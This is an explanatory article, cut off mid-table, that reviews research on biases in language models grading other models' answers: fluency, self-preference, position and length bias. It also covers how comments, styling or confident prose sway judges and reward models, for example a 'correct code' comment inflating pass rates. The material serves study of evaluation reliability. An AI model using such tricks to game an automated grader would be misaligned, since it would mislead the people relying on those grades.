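# Self-preference and fluency bias when language models grade other models' answers

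## How a language model grades an answer

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To find out how good a model's answers are, researchers and companies now often have a language model grade them, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The model that grades is the *judge* and the model whose answer it grades is the *candidate*, though sometimes one model is both.

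A judge may reward a well-written answer even when its content is wrong. It may also favour answers that it or a closely related model wrote. Both errors are hardest to catch when nobody has written down the correct answers, which is also when people most want a cheap judge.

The case for model judges is mostly that they save time and money. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) turned to them in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* because human ratings are slow and costly to collect, and a simple program cannot grade a travel blog post or an explanation of monetary policy. Older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference text, and they do poorly on questions with many good answers. A model judge also writes out reasons for its grade, which a person can read. In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini took an average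 of 1.65 seconds to give a single verdict.

### Three ways to ask for a grade

One test question in Zheng and colleagues' paper is simple enough to illustrate all three formats. Benjamin buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. How much does he pay? The correct answer is $280. One candidate answered $115 and another $295.

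In **pairwise comparison**, the judge receives the question and both answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In their standard prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to explain itself briefly before the verdict. On the bookshop question, GPT-4 chose the answer of $295. In its explanation, it worked out the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295. When it was asked the same question without seeing either answer, it got $280. GPT-4 could therefore do the sum, and seeing the wrong answer seems to have caused the error. A verdict for one answer also means only that the judge preferred it to the other, and here both answers were wrong.

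In **direct scoring**, the judge sees a single answer and returns a number, such as a score from 1 to 10. The $295 answer might get a 9 from a judge that accepts the total, or a 2 from one that checks it. It might also get a 5 for being clear and nearly right, but a reader couldn't tell that from the score alone. Direct scoring requires fewer judgments when there are many candidates, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates (20 candidates make 190 pairs). But Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

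**Rubric grading** breaks the mark into yes-or-no verdicts on stated criteria. For Benjamin's books, these could be "multiplies each price by the number of copies", "states a total in dollars" and "gives the total as $280". The last criterion gives the judge the correct answer. Without it, a tidy answer of $295 can meet all the others. Rubrics can be very large in practice. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 separate criteria, some of which deduct points when the candidate's answer meets them.

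A rubric can contain any criterion, including a pleasant tone, so using one does not guarantee objective grading. Rubrics can also be combined with other grading formats. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave judges the same criteria in all three formats and changed only what the judge had to return: a yes or no, a fraction such as "2/3", or a choice between two answers. Adding criteria to a plain pairwise prompt can greatly improve a judge's agreement with experts. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), the judge DeepSeek-V3-0324 agreed with experts on content-writing tasks at a kappa of 0.49 without criteria, and at 0.79 when it marked each criterion before giving an overall verdict. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.) On summaries, a checklist given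 as guidance brought a smaller gain, from 0.61 to 0.68.

### Grading with an answer key and without one

When grading correctness, whether the judge sees the right answer matters more than the format. An *answer key* is a set of labels from people, tests or programs that settles which answers are correct. With a key in the prompt, the judge mostly has to decide whether the answer matches it, for example whether "it came to two hundred and eighty dollars" means the same as "$280", which is far easier than solving the problem.

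A judge can still grade incorrectly when it has an answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer in the key with a false one and told thirteen judge models to grade strictly against the key. Following that instruction meant accepting the false answer and rejecting the true one. On a set of science questions, with false answers drawn at random from other questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with correct keys to 49.8% with false ones, which is about chance. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The false keys were a deliberate provocation, but GPT-4o was clearly using what it had learned in training even when it had the key. That would matter wherever a key contains facts newer than the judge's training.

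In *reference-free grading*, the judge sees the question and the answer being graded, but no correct answer to compare it with. A typical prompt, from *VerifyBench* (2025), gives the judge a maths problem and a solution, and asks it to analyse both and end with a yes or no. The judge can rely on its own knowledge, including whatever it can work out while grading, and on how the answer reads: whether the steps seem to follow, whether the details sound specific, and whether the tone is confident. When it doesn't know enough to check the answer, it can rely only on how the answer reads.

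Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that model judges had trouble grading answers to questions they could not answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with human graders was high. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person helped so much that a small model (Qwen 2.5 7B) with good references agreed with human graders more than GPT-4o did with machine-written ones.

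Badshah and colleagues also found that when GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded answers to factual questions without an answer key or a web search, they tended to err by accepting wrong answers. For example, one model answered that Erica Campbell sings the theme song of the television series *Half & Half*. The judges accepted this, but a web search identified the singer as Melonie Daniels. When GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers to questions that require combining several facts, its agreement with three human graders was a kappa of 0.38. Letting it search the web raised that to 0.70. These are older and mostly small models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current ones.

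In what Zheng and colleagues called reference-guided grading, GPT-4 first solved the problem alone, then graded the candidates' answers using its own solution as the reference. On ten maths questions, each run in both orders, this reduced the number of times GPT-4 passed a wrong answer from 14 out of 20 to 3. When it was only told to solve the problem before grading, with the candidates' answers already in view, it still passed a wrong answer 6 times. The improvement is large, but the sample is tiny. The result fits the bookshop case, where the trouble came from seeing the wrong answer first. The name is misleading because the reference is the judge's own solution rather than an answer key, so it will be wrong if the judge can't solve the problem.

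### Why training might give a judge a taste in prose

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first train it to continue all kinds of text. In *instruction tuning*, they train it on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions. In *preference training*, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that won. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters may favor headings, complete sentences and an assured tone, partly because good answers often have them and partly because they are much quicker to notice than facts are to check. A model trained on those choices could learn to associate such prose with quality, and apply that association when it later works as a judge.

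This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it so far is indirect. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inevitably pick up the raters' biases, but this applies to models trained specifically to judge. Zheng and colleagues found more suggestive evidence when they trained LLaMA-7B, an early model from Meta, on about 3,000 selected chatbot conversations. GPT-4's average mark for the model's answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a small set of conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. Some of the gain must reflect better answers, since a model that has never learned to answer requests often repeats itself or drifts off topic. The experiment also varied the training of the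 model being graded, whereas showing where the judge's preferences come from would require varying the judge's training.

### Telling the biases apart

A judge shows *fluency bias* when it scores an answer higher than its content deserves because the prose is smooth, structured or confident. It shows *self-preference* when it scores its own answers higher than their quality deserves, and *family preference* when it does the same for answers from other models in its family. For example, the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models overrates the smallest.

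*Position bias* depends on where an answer appears rather than on the answer itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed judges the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 23.8%, usually choosing whichever answer came first. The test was hard because the two answers were nearly equal in quality. Direct scoring has a similar problem, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a score's place in the list of options influenced all six of its judges. The usual remedy in pairwise comparison is to ask once in each order and count a win only if it holds both times. This does not correct fluency bias or self-preference, which depend on the answer itself.

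*Length bias*, which Zheng and colleagues called verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to favor an answer for being longer. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list before the original, adding words but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. The padding did little to improve the prose, so the test isolates length fairly well. Length is harder to isolate in ordinary answers, because longer ones also tend to have more headings and more detail, and a judge could be responding to any of these.

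Self-preference can similarly overlap with fluency bias. If a judge gives higher scores to the kind of prose it writes, it will favour its own answers even without recognising them. Some researchers study this using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model.

A high win rate alone does not prove any of these biases. Suppose that a judge and a rival model each answer 100 questions. Both are right on 50 and both wrong on 10, while only the judge is right on 30 and only the rival on 10. A flawless grader would prefer the judge's answer in 30 of the 40 cases where correctness decides, a win rate of 75% with no bias. The 10 questions that only the rival answered correctly are more revealing. Even there, a judge that accepts its own wrong answers may be lenient with every model, so Pombal and colleagues compare its leniency toward itself with its leniency toward unrelated models.

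In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models each choose sets of ingredients for a story, then score all the sets on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had chosen which. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets an average of 4.88 and the other models' sets 3.79. Nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best, so this gap alone doesn't show self-preference. xAI's Grok 4.3 scored its own sets lower than the others, at 3.68 against 4.35. After excluding two judges that gave almost every set the same score, and adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, the researchers found that models favored their own sets by an average of 0.003 points. The sets contained no prose by any of the models, so the result cannot rule out a preference that works through writing style.

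### What the first large study found

Most later work starts from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, who created two sources of human judgments. For MT-Bench, 58 graders, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the answer they prefer. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month.

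On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human graders 85% of the time, and the graders agreed with one another 81% of the time. This result did much to gain acceptance for model judges. But the figures exclude ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. When those verdicts are counted as ties, agreement on the first question of each conversation was 66% between GPT-4 and people, and 63% among people. Agreement also rose with the performance gap between the models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones.

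Newer judges also do well on the same measure. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the majority of three annotators on 89.3% of rubric verdicts, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The model graded slightly more harshly than they did.

Agreement with human graders is an unreliable test for fluency bias, though, because graders who are swayed by confident prose will agree with a judge that has the same weakness, and the agreement will look like accuracy. In the 2023 study, when graders disagreed with GPT-4 and then read its reasoning, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. The reasoning may have included something they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive.

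Zheng and colleagues named position bias, verbosity bias and "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology that they used for self-preference. They could demonstrate the first two directly by swapping two answers or padding one. For self-enhancement bias they had only win rates. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They wrote that they could not determine whether the bias existed because they had little data and the differences were small. A proper test would need the same answer in two styles, and they saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality.

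## Experiments that change the wording and keep the content

Fluency bias is easier to test than self-preference because nobody has to imitate a particular model's style. An experimenter, who knows whether an answer is correct even if the judge does not, rewrites it to read better or worse without changing how correct it is, then checks whether the grade changes.

Benjamin's books, which cost $280, give four possible answers:

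| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "$280." | A heading, the three subtotals in a neat list, and "The total is therefore $280." |
| Wrong | "$295." | The same heading and list, and "The total is therefore $295." |

If a judge picks the polished answer in the top row, its choice is a matter of taste and doesn't reduce accuracy, since both answers are right. That preference could still decide a close contest between two candidates that are right equally often. Accuracy falls when the judge chooses wrongly in the diagonal pair, preferring the polished $295 to the plain $280. The polish may not be the cause, though, because a judge that can't add would miss the error in any wording. So the experimenter also needs to compare the answers within a column, where both have the same style and only one is right. If the judge does well there and badly on the diagonal, the difference in style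 caused the errors.

When a judge passes or fails one answer at a time, the bottom row matters most. If the judge passes the polished $295 more often than the plain $295, the polish has raised its *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers that it marks correct. The remaining diagonal, polished $280 against plain $295, makes a biased judge look accurate, because preferring polish leads it to the right answer.

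### Early versions of the test

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, then corrected by hand the answers that did not follow instructions. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were correct but written as an English learner might write them. Each kind had versions of about 100 and 50 words. GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1 and crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 pairs.

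Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. If one kind of answer is rated *d* points above another, its expected score against the lower-rated kind is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so equal ratings give 50% and a lead of 110 points gives about 65%.

| Kind of answer | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1482 | 1320 | 1162 | 1091 |
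| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1206 | 1182 | 1024 | 1032 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 1096 | 1052 | 1029 | 970 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 861 | 979 | 892 | 1025 |
| Correct, with bad grammar, 100 words | 771 | 904 | 1108 | 1015 |

GPT-4 rated longer answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones. It also rated answers with major errors above answers with bad grammar, while the experts rated the ones with bad grammar 216 points higher. One major error was advice to treat stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day. The crowd workers gave all five types of answer nearly the same rating.

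The comparison with the short answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges had instructions to consider the level of detail and a 50-word answer contains less of it. The grammar result is harder to justify. In some of its explanations, GPT-4 pointed out the mistakes in an answer with major errors but still preferred it to the short correct one. When Wu and Aji asked it to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, GPT-4 took factual errors into account much better.

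Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, crossed correctness with style more systematically, but they tested reward models. A *reward model* is a language model adapted to score an answer with a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which somebody has chosen the better one, adjusting it to give the chosen answer the higher score. They then use its scores to steer a chatbot's preference training. If training leads chat models to prefer certain styles of prose, reward models could be one source of that preference.

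The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a correct and a wrong response, mostly written by GPT-4o, and each response has a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with headings and other formatting. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers the three comparisons in which both responses have the same style, "easy" accuracy covers the three in which the correct response has the richer style, and "hard" accuracy covers the three in which the wrong response does.

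A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

Across all nine comparisons, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best of nearly 40 models, chose correctly 70.1% of the time. On the hard comparisons, the best models scored only 46.6%. Random guessing would score 50%, so ignorance alone can't explain that figure. In the general-knowledge part, though, answers meant to match in style still differed in length. The detailed plain-text wrong answers averaged 406 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the correct ones 351, so a preference for longer answers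 would favour the wrong one. In mathematics the two lengths were almost identical.

The 46.6% figure was measured on reward models from 2024, not on newer ones or on a chatbot asked to grade for correctness and ignore formatting.

### A judge choosing between two right answers

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, an ACL student workshop paper, Datta and Baitalik (2026) studied one feature of style, whether an answer is assertive or hedged. An assertive answer states a fact, and a hedged one puts "I think" or "probably" in front of it. They wrote correct and incorrect answers to 320 short factual questions in both styles and in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), 5,120 answers in total. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw the correct answer every time.

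When both answers were correct, the judge picked the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and declared a tie in the other four. Datta and Baitalik had asked for the *more correct* answer and allowed ties, so the judge should have declared a tie every time. But its preference for assertive wording almost never led it to choose a wrong answer over a correct one. When a hedged correct answer faced an assertive wrong one, it picked the wrong one in only two of 1,280 pairs.

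The judge could see the answer key, so it had little chance to lose accuracy. A judge without a key might rely on assertiveness to grade answers to questions it can't answer itself, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Datta and Baitalik had expected the judge to penalise hedged answers, because earlier work had found this penalty even when judges graded answers one at a time. Their own pilot seemed to show it too, with the judge accepting 95% of the correct assertive answers and 60% of the correct hedged ones. But the pilot used only five questions, and the gap was seven answers out of 20. When they read through the errors, they found that some of their Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, so they rewrote the templates. The penalty disappeared in the full experiment, where the judge accepted 99.84% of the assertive answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones. Seven of the ten remaining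 errors came from a question whose right answer was the Moon and whose supposedly wrong answer was Luna, another name for the Moon.

The preference in pairs remained after these repairs, but Datta and Baitalik limit this finding to short factual answers that a judge compares with a reference. A bare assertion looks more like the reference than a sentence beginning "I think", so the judge may have been rewarding resemblance. Consistent with this, when both answers were wrong and neither matched the reference, the judge declared a tie in 1,134 of 1,280 pairs. They used one judge and one prompt, and had no human graders for comparison. Hedging is also partly a matter of content, since "Probably Canberra" tells the reader how sure the speaker is, which someone about to act on the answer may want to know.

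### Comments and variable names in code

Code suits this kind of test because an edit can change how a program looks without changing what it does. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected human solutions to beginners' programming-contest problems, 200 correct and 200 wrong in each of five languages. The judges saw the task and the program but no tests or reference solution, so the grading was reference-free.

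The researchers removed the original comments, which don't affect how a program runs, and then made one change at a time. They added a comment reading "correct code", a comment attributing the program to an expert or a beginner, or comments that misdescribed the task. In other versions, they replaced the variable names with 24 random letters or added a function that the program never used.

The table gives some of the results for Python. The first number in each cell is the judge's *true acceptance rate*, the share of correct programs that it marks correct, and the second is its false acceptance rate.

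| Judge | Unedited | "Correct code" comment | Random variable names | Misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% / 36.9% | 92.2% / 49.0% | 87.3% / 44.6% | 60.5% / 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% / 36.5% | 88.1% / 48.2% | 84.3% / 48.2% | 68.8% / 23.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% / 19.3% | 82.8% / 34.7% | 73.0% / 31.0% | 48.7% / 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% / 16.5% | 83.3% / 41.9% | 50.0% / 18.1% | 24.5% / 7.0% |

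The edits mostly made the judges more lenient or more severe toward all the programs, whether or not they were correct. Overall accuracy can hide this shift. With the "correct code" comment, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%. Llama's rose from 66.3% to 70.7%, because it had been rejecting half the correct programs and the comment made it less strict. But GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 60.8% to 70.6%, although only half the programs in this set are correct. A candidate that added the comment to everything it wrote would seem to have improved by almost ten points.

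Fluency bias doesn't explain all of these results. Labeling a program as correct adds a claim about its quality. Random variable names also increased acceptance, even though they make a program harder for a person to read. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may take long names for a sign of sophistication. Length alone could also explain some of the increase. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but with eight, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89.3% of correct programs and 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 79.7% and 36.5%. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of extra length.

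They also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. This reduced the influence of the misleading comments, but the "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points and of wrong ones by 6.7. Gemini's accuracy on the unedited programs also fell, from 71.6% to about 66.8%. The comments would have no effect on the test results if the tests were actually run.

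### Planted errors, one answer at a time and in pairs

Researchers can also keep the style and introduce errors into the content, so that the wrong answer reads as smoothly as the right one. They then measure how often the judge detects the errors. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, did this with Korean answers that people had rated highly. An annotator added false information by changing a word, a sentence or a longer passage. The researchers kept the 54 altered answers in which all three reviewers could confirm the error.

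When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded these 54 answers one at a time, each pointed out the error in 9. Most of the errors they missed were small changes. GPT-4o caught one of the 34 altered words, and Claude caught none. When the judges saw each altered answer next to its original, GPT-4o identified the error in 26 cases and Claude in 32.

The pairwise format helped here because the two texts were almost identical, so any difference between them was probably the error. Datta and Baitalik's judge may likewise have focused on the only difference between its two answers, the phrase "I think". Putting two answers side by side draws attention to the difference, whether or not it matters. Son and colleagues add that near-identical pairs are rare in practice, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary comparisons.

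GPT-4o and Claude also sometimes chose the correct answer without identifying the real error. They chose the original in 36 and 37 of the 54 pairs, respectively, and the researchers found 13 and 16 cases in which the judges invented a reason for telling the two answers apart. Two reward models chose the original in only 23 and 21 pairs, which is below half, though with 54 pairs either result could be due to chance.

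Judges penalized planted factual errors much more heavily in Gao, Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025). On a ten-point scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave clean answers an average of 9.20 and answers with planted errors an average of 3.38. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell from 8.96 to 3.22. Both models are newer than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's average also fell, from 9.12 to 4.00, though it had missed 45 of Son and colleagues' 54 errors. Differences in the errors and questions must account for much of the gap between the two studies. GPT-4o itself wrote the errors for Gao, Chen and colleagues, whereas Son and colleagues' annotator worked in Korean and often changed a single word.

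Gao and colleagues also found that padding an answer slightly lowered its score, from 9.12 to 8.78 with GPT-4o as judge. They take this as a sign that a well-prompted modern judge isn't swayed by length, but their choice of answers makes that hard to establish. They used the 50 clean answers that a GPT-4o judge had scored highest, so a bonus for style could raise the average by less than a point before reaching the top of the scale. They also kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o still gave it at least 9, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 4.00 that GPT-4o later gave the answers with errors.

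### Scientific ideas in fifteen versions

Many of the things judges are asked to grade, such as research proposals, have no answer key. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took the ideas of 600 papers from two machine-learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 write fifteen versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, making the idea wordier, grander or more confident. Others changed the substance by adding useful detail, removing the idea's support or introducing a flaw in its logic. A few combined the two, such as a flawed idea in confident prose. The judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity, once without any related papers, once with papers from the same field, and once with papers retrieved for that idea.

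The benchmark, SciStyleBench, has three metrics. The *Style Bias Index* is the average absolute difference between the scores of a restyled idea and a simple paraphrase of it, so lower is better. The *Substance Recognition Rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the stronger version above the weaker one. The *Adversarial Win Rate* is the same share for pairs in which the stronger version is written plainly and the weaker one persuasively.

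Four general-purpose models, used directly as judges, averaged 0.566, 0.504 and 0.554 on the three measures. The last two averages are close to what random guessing would give, but those measures count ties as failures, so a judge that gives many equal scores can fall below 0.5 without ever preferring the weaker idea. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, is an extreme case. With papers from the same field in its prompt, it had a Style Bias Index of only 0.078, but it scored zero on the other two measures, apparently because it gave nearly everything the same mark. Ji and colleagues therefore insist on reading the three scores together.

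The judges behind these averages also differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B had Adversarial Win Rates of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25 in the three settings, while Qwen3.5-4B, a model half its size, had 0.94, 0.85 and 0.91. Without Llama, the average rises from 0.554 to 0.70.

The Style Bias Index ignores direction, so it can't show whether grand prose raised or lowered the scores. It also counts any randomness in the judge's scoring as bias. The largest shifts were in clarity, at 1.185 points, but a wordier version of an idea may be less clear, so these shifts may reflect accurate grading rather than bias.

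Ji and colleagues then tried to correct the judges. Telling them to consider the influence of style before scoring made little difference (0.581, 0.551 and 0.571). Training a second model, the *extractor*, to read the idea first worked better. The extractor writes notes that describe the text's style and how far it departs from neutral, and adds an instruction such as not to reward rhetorical elaboration. The judge gets these notes along with the idea and is otherwise unchanged. The researchers trained the extractor by comparing a judge given its notes with a judge given ideal notes, and adjusting the extractor to bring the two judges' outputs closer together.

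With the extractor, the averages were 0.501, 0.759 and 0.899. The judges became much better at recognising the stronger idea, even when it was written in plainer prose. But their sensitivity to style barely fell, and for Qwen3.5-27B it rose in all three settings, for example from 0.308 to 0.500 without related papers. The versions also moved further in the rankings, by an average of 2.817 places, compared with 2.116 for the direct judges. Some of that movement is desirable because a flawed version should fall. The extractor was also trained on labelled examples of rewriting like those in the benchmark, so it could have more difficulty describing a style that was not in its training data.

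### Where the edits fall short

All these experiments depend on rewriting that leaves the content unchanged, but the rewriting often changes it slightly. Ji and colleagues asked people to check samples of their rewritten ideas. They report in the text that 93.1% of 320 pairs kept the same scientific substance, while their table gives 92.5% of 240. For the most extravagant style, which combined a grand vision with claims of novelty and practical value, the figure in the table was 87.5%, and the checkers thought the quality had stayed the same in only 82.5% of pairs. That style was therefore the most likely to have changed the idea, and some of the apparent bias may be a fair response to a different proposal. Shortening an answer can also change its content. GPT-4o produced RM-Bench's concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, and a summary of a mathematical solution can leave out steps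 that a grader would want to see.

The experiments also reveal little about how much harm the bias does in ordinary grading, because the researchers chose how many pairs would have a better-written wrong answer. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pairs from normal use have exactly one correct answer, and that the wrong answer is better written in 60 of those 300. A judge that gets 45% of the 60 wrong, about the rate for the direct judges in SciStyleBench, makes 27 mistakes, or 2.7% of all the pairs. If the wrong answer were better written in 200 of the 300, the same judge would make 90 mistakes. Some of these mistakes would happen in any style. The experiments can estimate the 45% error rate, but finding out how often the wrong answer is better written in normal use requires unedited answers. Feuer and colleagues (2025) examined such answers in *Style Outweighs Substance*, comparing judges' preferences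 with separate measures of knowledge, safety and instruction-following.

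## Judges' marks compared with examiners and answer-key benchmarks

In an observational study, researchers have a judge mark candidates' unedited answers, then compare its marks with a measure they trust more, such as experts' marks for the same answers or the candidates' scores on a separate benchmark with an answer key. The answers keep the mix of good prose and errors that the candidates actually produce, and researchers don't risk changing the content by accident through rewriting. But a candidate that writes better may also know more, or less, and without a reworded version of its answers, researchers can't tell whether the judge rewarded the writing or the knowledge.

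### Scores from a judge and scores from answer keys

Feuer and colleagues studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark of 500 user questions. A judge with no answer key compares each candidate's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, an early GPT-4, and the candidate's score is roughly its win rate. The standard judge at the time was GPT-4-1106-preview, an OpenAI model from November 2023.

They compared eight leading models' rankings on this benchmark with their rankings on HELM and LiveBench, which have answer keys, and on Chatbot Arena, which relies on visitors' votes. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

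| | LiveBench | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (model judge) | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The two benchmarks with answer keys correlated with each other at 0.94, and the two based on preferences at 0.81. With only eight models, though, the 95% confidence interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9 by the usual formula, so these figures don't establish that the judge agreed with the answer keys less than the human voters did. The voters' rankings also differed from the answer-key rankings, so a model judge can't be the only reason for the gap.

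Feuer and colleagues then built SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style) from 19 existing benchmarks that have answer keys, with 152,380 questions in all. They grouped the benchmarks into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. More than four-fifths of the questions test safety and only about 740 test instruction following, so the instruction-following scores are much less precise.

Preference training produced the clearest contrast with the judge's marks. The researchers gave the same preference training to three versions of Llama 3 8B, each instruction-tuned on a different dataset. The table shows the models' scores before and after this training.

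| Instruction data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The Magpie model's score from the judge more than doubled while its measured knowledge fell. Going by Arena-Hard scores alone, all three models seem to have improved greatly. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judge preferences "do not correlate" with the three measures, which is too strong for the Magpie model, whose safety score rose by five points. The tests also use different tasks, so some of the gap may not be the judge's error. A model could learn to explain code more clearly and deserve a higher Arena-Hard score without knowing more facts.

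### Inferring the weight of style

To find out what the judges were rewarding, Feuer and colleagues changed the prompt so that each judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict, with no instruction about which mattered most. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all versions from 2023 or 2024 and well behind current models. For each judge, the researchers calculated how closely the candidates' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores.

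| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

From this they infer that judges put style above correctness. The correlations are striking, but they don't measure how much each criterion influenced the verdict. If a judge always picked the winner on correctness alone and then also gave it the better mark for style, style would correlate perfectly with the verdict without having influenced it.

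Feuer and colleagues' own factor analysis makes this hard to rule out. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why several marks rise and fall together. In 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style depended about equally on a single quantity, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. Correctness also varied partly on its own, but the three marks overlap too much for anyone to separate their contributions.

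The prompt's definition of style adds to the doubt. It rewarded varied vocabulary and a conversational tone, and penalized needless lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. Yet one small model that outranked GPT-4 wrote answers that the researchers describe as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. A judge applying that definition should have given those answers poor marks for style, so the judge's style marks may have followed its overall verdict.

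The researchers also altered one model's answers directly and had GPT-4o-mini judge them. Reversing one important fact in each answer cut the model's score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic cut it by 96%. However, the sarcasm ran through the whole text, while the error was often in a single sentence, such as advice to format data inconsistently in a long plan for a chatbot. Inserting references into another model's answers cut that model's score by nearly half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

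### A Polish legal examination

Having experts and a judge model mark the same scripts removes differences between tests as a factor. Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts, and applicants for membership must draft a judgment from the facts of a case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave this task to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the three scripts. GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

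| Script by | Substance, out of 90 (committee / GPT-4o) | Language, out of 10 (committee / GPT-4o) | Total (committee / GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 / 80 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
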